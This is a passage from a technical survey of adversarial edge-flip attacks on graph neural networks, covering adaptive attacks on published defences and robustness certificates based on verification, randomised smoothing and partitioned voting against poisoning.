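2. Compute the gradient for these b pairs only, update their weights and project them onto the budget.
3. Keep the pairs that still have a positive weight and replace the others with new random pairs. If more than half are positive, replace the half with the smallest weights.
4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs, adjust the remaining weights further and draw a set of at most Δ flips.

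Memory use grows with the block size b rather than with the square of the number of nodes. This works because the solution contains at most Δ flips, so nearly all weights end up at zero. On a large graph, most pairs never enter a block, but Geisler and colleagues argue that an attack need not test every edge to be effective. On small graphs, PR-BCD did about as much damage as full PGD over a wide range of block sizes. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, so if an attack does little damage there, the block may just have been too small. Geisler and colleagues used these methods to attack all predictions at once on graphs with up to 2.5 million nodes, and single predictions on graphs with up to 111 million.

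The projection in PR-BCD enforces only the global budget. Finding the closest weights that also respect a limit at every node is much harder, so Gosch and colleagues replaced the projection in LR-BCD with a greedy step borrowed from the knapsack problem. The attack considers the flips from highest weight to lowest and accepts each one that fits within the remaining global budget and the remaining local budgets of both its endpoints.

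Suppose Δ = 2, each node may take part in at most one flip, and the candidates are v–a with weight 0.9, v–b with 0.7 and c–d with 0.4. Under the global budget alone, the attacker would choose the two flips at v. LR-BCD accepts v–a, skips v–b because v has no budget left, and accepts c–d. In the final round it applies every accepted flip in full, so the altered graph always obeys the budgets and there are no random samples to discard.

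This step is quick but not always optimal. If the candidates are u–v with weight 0.9, u–a with 0.8 and v–b with 0.8, it accepts only u–v, although it could have accepted the other two together for a total weight of 1.6.

### Attacks built for the defence

Each of these algorithms can stop short of the worst graph, so the accuracy that remains after an attack is an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy. A defence can look strong because it makes the search fail. Jaccard-GCN, for example, deletes every link between nodes with dissimilar features before training. Attacks computed on an ordinary GCN add mostly such links, so the defence removes them and accuracy stays high. An adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence, will add only links between nodes that are similar enough to be kept.

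Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and found that virtually none had been tested against an adaptive attack. Before running any experiments, they picked seven, usually the most cited in each category: Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, ProGNN, GRAND, GNNGuard, RGCN and Soft-Median-GDC. They attacked each on Cora-ML and Citeseer with five data splits, before and after training, targeting both single nodes and the whole test set. Global budgets went up to 15% of the edges. Local attacks used 120 targets per split, with degrees from 1 to 25, and budgets of up to twice the target's degree. They tuned the defences to be as robust as possible at the same clean accuracy, so that poor settings could not explain a failure.

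To build each attack, they first worked out how the defence operates and tried simple attacks, such as transferring flips from a related model. They then ran a gradient-based attack on the defended model, replaced any component that made the gradients useless, chose a suitable loss such as the tanh margin, and tuned the attack's settings. They used the replacements only to find the flips, which they always tested against the complete defence.

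SVD-GCN filters out most isolated false links by replacing the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, a simpler matrix built from the strongest patterns in the links. Gradients through this step are unstable, and a standard Nettack attack wastes its budget on flips that the approximation removes. Mujkanovic and colleagues kept the approximation of the clean matrix fixed and weighted each flip by how well it fits the strong patterns. The resulting flips often linked to high-degree nodes and survived the filter. A global budget of 2% of the edges was enough to bring accuracy on Cora-ML below 24%. A first version of this attack took about three days of work, and the one against Jaccard-GCN took half an hour.

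"Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?" compares models across budgets by the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. For global attacks, it counts only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores links, because below that line ignoring the links would be more accurate. Adaptive attacks reduced these areas by 40% on average compared with attacks transferred from an ordinary GCN, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Under global attacks, almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others were about equal to it. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in some settings.

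They also published the altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that loses its advantage on any of them is not robust, but passing all of them is only weak evidence that it is. Without the graphs made specifically for it, SVD-GCN would have passed part of the test.

In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) ran adaptive attacks on single nodes. Only three of the defences they tested, SoftMedian, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN, clearly beat an ordinary GCN, and with larger budgets even these did worse than a network that ignores links. They explain that all three replace the average over neighbours with something close to a median. In the toy graph, one new neighbour with the score −3 lowers the average to −0.2, but the median of the four scores is 0.6 and the prediction stays correct. Three new neighbours with the score −1 lower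 the median to −0.4. A median protects against a few extreme neighbours but fails when the added neighbours make up half the neighbourhood. Hou and colleagues propose a rule that gives no weight to neighbours that differ too much from the node. An attacker who knows this rule would look for neighbours just inside the threshold.

Testing practice has changed only partly since 2022. *RGDM* (2026), a defence that adds synthetic links to the graph, still describes attacking first and defending afterwards as the common protocol, but it also tests against an attacker who knows the defence. In one variant, the attacker runs Metattack with a budget of 25% after the synthetic links are added, and the defence keeps a statistically significant advantage over SG-GSR, the defended model that it trains on this graph. An attacker in practice is more likely to control the original graph, and attacking the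 graph with the added links does not show which changes to the original would survive the defence.

*GPromptShield* (2026) attributes the failures to defences that rely on one property of false links, since an attacker can evade them by adding only links with the right value of that property. It suggests using detectors trained on links produced by attacks instead. These detectors don't need a hand-picked rule, but an attacker with access to the detector can search for links that it accepts.

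Ngo and colleagues leave fully adaptive attacks out of their benchmark, so its error rates for defended models say little about the worst case.

### Proving that no admissible graph works

A robustness certificate answers the attacker's question in the negative. For a node v, it proves that

min margin_v(G′) > 0, with the minimum over all G′ in Φ(G),

where the margin compares the class predicted on the clean graph with the best other class. An attacker tries to find one graph with a negative margin, and the certificate proves that there is none.

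For the toy graph, the earlier count of flips is such a proof. Each flip lowers the total score of 2.2 by at most 1, so no two flips can make it negative.

A real GNN has several layers and non-linear steps, so such short proofs are rare. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* lists the edges the attacker may change, sets a global budget and a local budget for each node, and uses constraint solving to find the worst-case margin. The answer is exact, so it is either a proof of robustness or a counterexample, but the solver may take a long time to find it.

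Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, improved on earlier tools for edge changes by replacing powerful general-purpose solvers with partial ones. A partial solver runs in polynomial time and can rule out many graphs at once, but it cannot always settle the question. In the toy graph with Δ = 2, suppose the search has already deleted one neighbour. The total is then 1.2, and the one remaining flip can lower it only to 0.2, so the search can skip every possible second flip. If the check is inconclusive, the search can fix one more edge and try again.

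An inexact proof method may fail to certify a robust node. The share of certified nodes is therefore a lower bound on the share of robust nodes, and the share that an attack fails to flip is an upper bound. If the two bounds are close, the true share is known quite precisely.

### Voting over random graphs

Randomised smoothing, the method behind the Cora-ML certificates described earlier, takes a majority vote of the GNN's predictions over randomly altered copies of the graph, so it doesn't require analysing the GNN itself. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, make the copies by deleting each existing edge with probability p₋ and adding each missing edge with probability p₊. Akhondzadeh and colleagues explain that the vote changes only slowly as the input changes, whatever the underlying model does. The guarantee applies to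 the vote, not to the GNN on its own.

Gosch and colleagues used p₋ = 0.6 and p₊ = 0.01 in their study of adversarial training. Suppose an attacker deletes one edge. In random copies of the clean graph G, that edge is present 40% of the time. In random copies of G′ it is present 1% of the time, and all other pairs of nodes behave the same way in both. Let p be the share of votes for the predicted class on G. In the worst case, 0.4 of this share comes from copies that contain the edge, and these make up only 0.01 of the copies of G′. The rest comes from copies without the edge, which are 0.99/0.6 = 1.65 times as common for G′ as for G. The share of votes on G′ is therefore at least

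0.01 + 1.65 (p − 0.4),

which is more than one half if p is above 0.697.

If the attacker adds an edge instead, that edge is missing from 99% of the copies of G and from 60% of the copies of G′. In the worst case, all votes for the predicted class come from copies without the edge, and the share falls to 0.6/0.99 · p, so the prediction is safe if p is above 0.825.

The same reasoning works for several flips. Bojchevski and colleagues sort the copies by how many of the attacked pairs the noise has flipped. With r₊ additions and r₋ deletions there are only r₊ + r₋ + 1 groups, however large the graph. The table gives the share of votes a class needs when the certificate compares it with all other classes together.

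| Changes allowed anywhere in the graph | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 1 deletion | 69.7% |
| 5 deletions | 95.9% |
| 1 addition | 82.5% |
| 3 additions | 99.0% |

Additions need a larger majority because the noise rarely adds edges, so random copies of a graph with an extra edge look quite different from random copies of the clean one. Adding edges more often would lower these thresholds, but most of the graph's edges would then be random. Bojchevski and colleagues calculate that p₊ = 0.01 gives each node in Cora-ML about 28 random links, compared with about six real ones. With p₋ = 0.6, only two or three of the real links remain.

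In practice, the share of votes is estimated from a sample. Gosch and colleagues drew 100,000 copies and accepted a 5% probability that the guarantee is wrong. They report certified accuracy, the percentage of nodes for which the vote is correct and provably unchanged. The table shows their results on Citeseer. Adversarial training used attacks with local limits, except in the last row.

| Model | No change | 3 additions | 5 deletions |
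|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 38.3 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| GCN, adversarially trained | 35.3 | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| GPRGNN | 56.2 | 44.1 | 46.1 |
| Soft Median | 63.5 | 62.0 | 62.3 |
| GPRGNN, adversarially trained | 72.3 | 69.1 | 69.8 |
| GPRGNN, adversarially trained without local limits | 71.2 | 70.7 | 70.7 |

The ordinary GCN classifies 72.0% of the nodes correctly without noise, so the random edges alone lower its accuracy by about 34 points. Hardly any of its remaining votes reach a 95% majority. The adversarially trained GPRGNN loses only about three points at either radius.

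Part of this advantage may come from relying less on links. A network that ignores links gives the same answer on every copy, so it is certified for any number of flips. The GPRGNN trained without local limits, the version that tends to neglect the graph, loses the least. Three additions can also change the true class of a paper with one or two citations, so some of these certificates may guarantee over-robust predictions.

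### A certificate against poisoning

Random copies of the graph at prediction time do not help if the attacker changed the graph before training. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from work on images. The method splits the edges into k groups, trains a separate model on each group and lets the models vote. Adding or deleting an edge affects only one group, so it changes at most one vote. If 500 of 800 models vote for one class and 199 for the runner-up, adding or deleting 150 edges before training cannot change the outcome.

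A fixed function of the two nodes' features decides which group an edge belongs to, so adding an edge does not move other edges to a different group. This works only if the attacker does not change the features. Training must also be deterministic, so that a model whose group is unchanged gives the same vote. The guarantee then holds with certainty, unlike the one from smoothing. Splitting the training labels in the same way certifies against false labels. Splitting both edges and labels covers both attacks, with the two kinds of change added together.

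With k groups, the vote can withstand at most k/2 changes, so a strong guarantee needs many groups. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, enough for 1,000 groups, and earlier work certified 50% of predictions on it against 392 false labels. Graphs have much less data to divide. With k = 800, the vote on Cora-ML could in principle withstand 400 flips, about 5% of the edges, but each model would train on only about ten edges. With 80 groups of labels, accuracy on Cora-ML fell to about 40%, compared with 78.8% for a single GCN.

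Gosch, Chen and colleagues therefore add edges and labels to each model's group. To add edges, they train a first GNN on the few available edges, connect nodes that it confidently assigns to the same class, and train a second GNN on the result. To add labels, they spread the known labels along the edges and then add the model's own most confident predictions. Because each model uses only the data in its own group, a change still affects only one vote.

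This raised accuracy on the unattacked graph to around 80% for the label certificate and 76% for the edge certificate. A neural network that ignores links reached between 68% and 74% on the four citation networks in the study, and no edge flip can affect it. An edge certificate is therefore useful only where certified accuracy is above that baseline. In the study, an earlier certificate of this type stays below the baseline, and the study's own certificate starts only a few points above it.

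Certifying against both attacks at once is harder still. On the smaller graphs, Gosch, Chen and colleagues could use only about ten groups, and hardly any certified accuracy remained after a single false label or edge. The method of adding links assumes that neighbours tend to share a class, so it does not suit graphs like Chameleon and Squirrel. It also takes too much computation on the citation network with 169,000 papers, where the team could certify predictions only against false labels.
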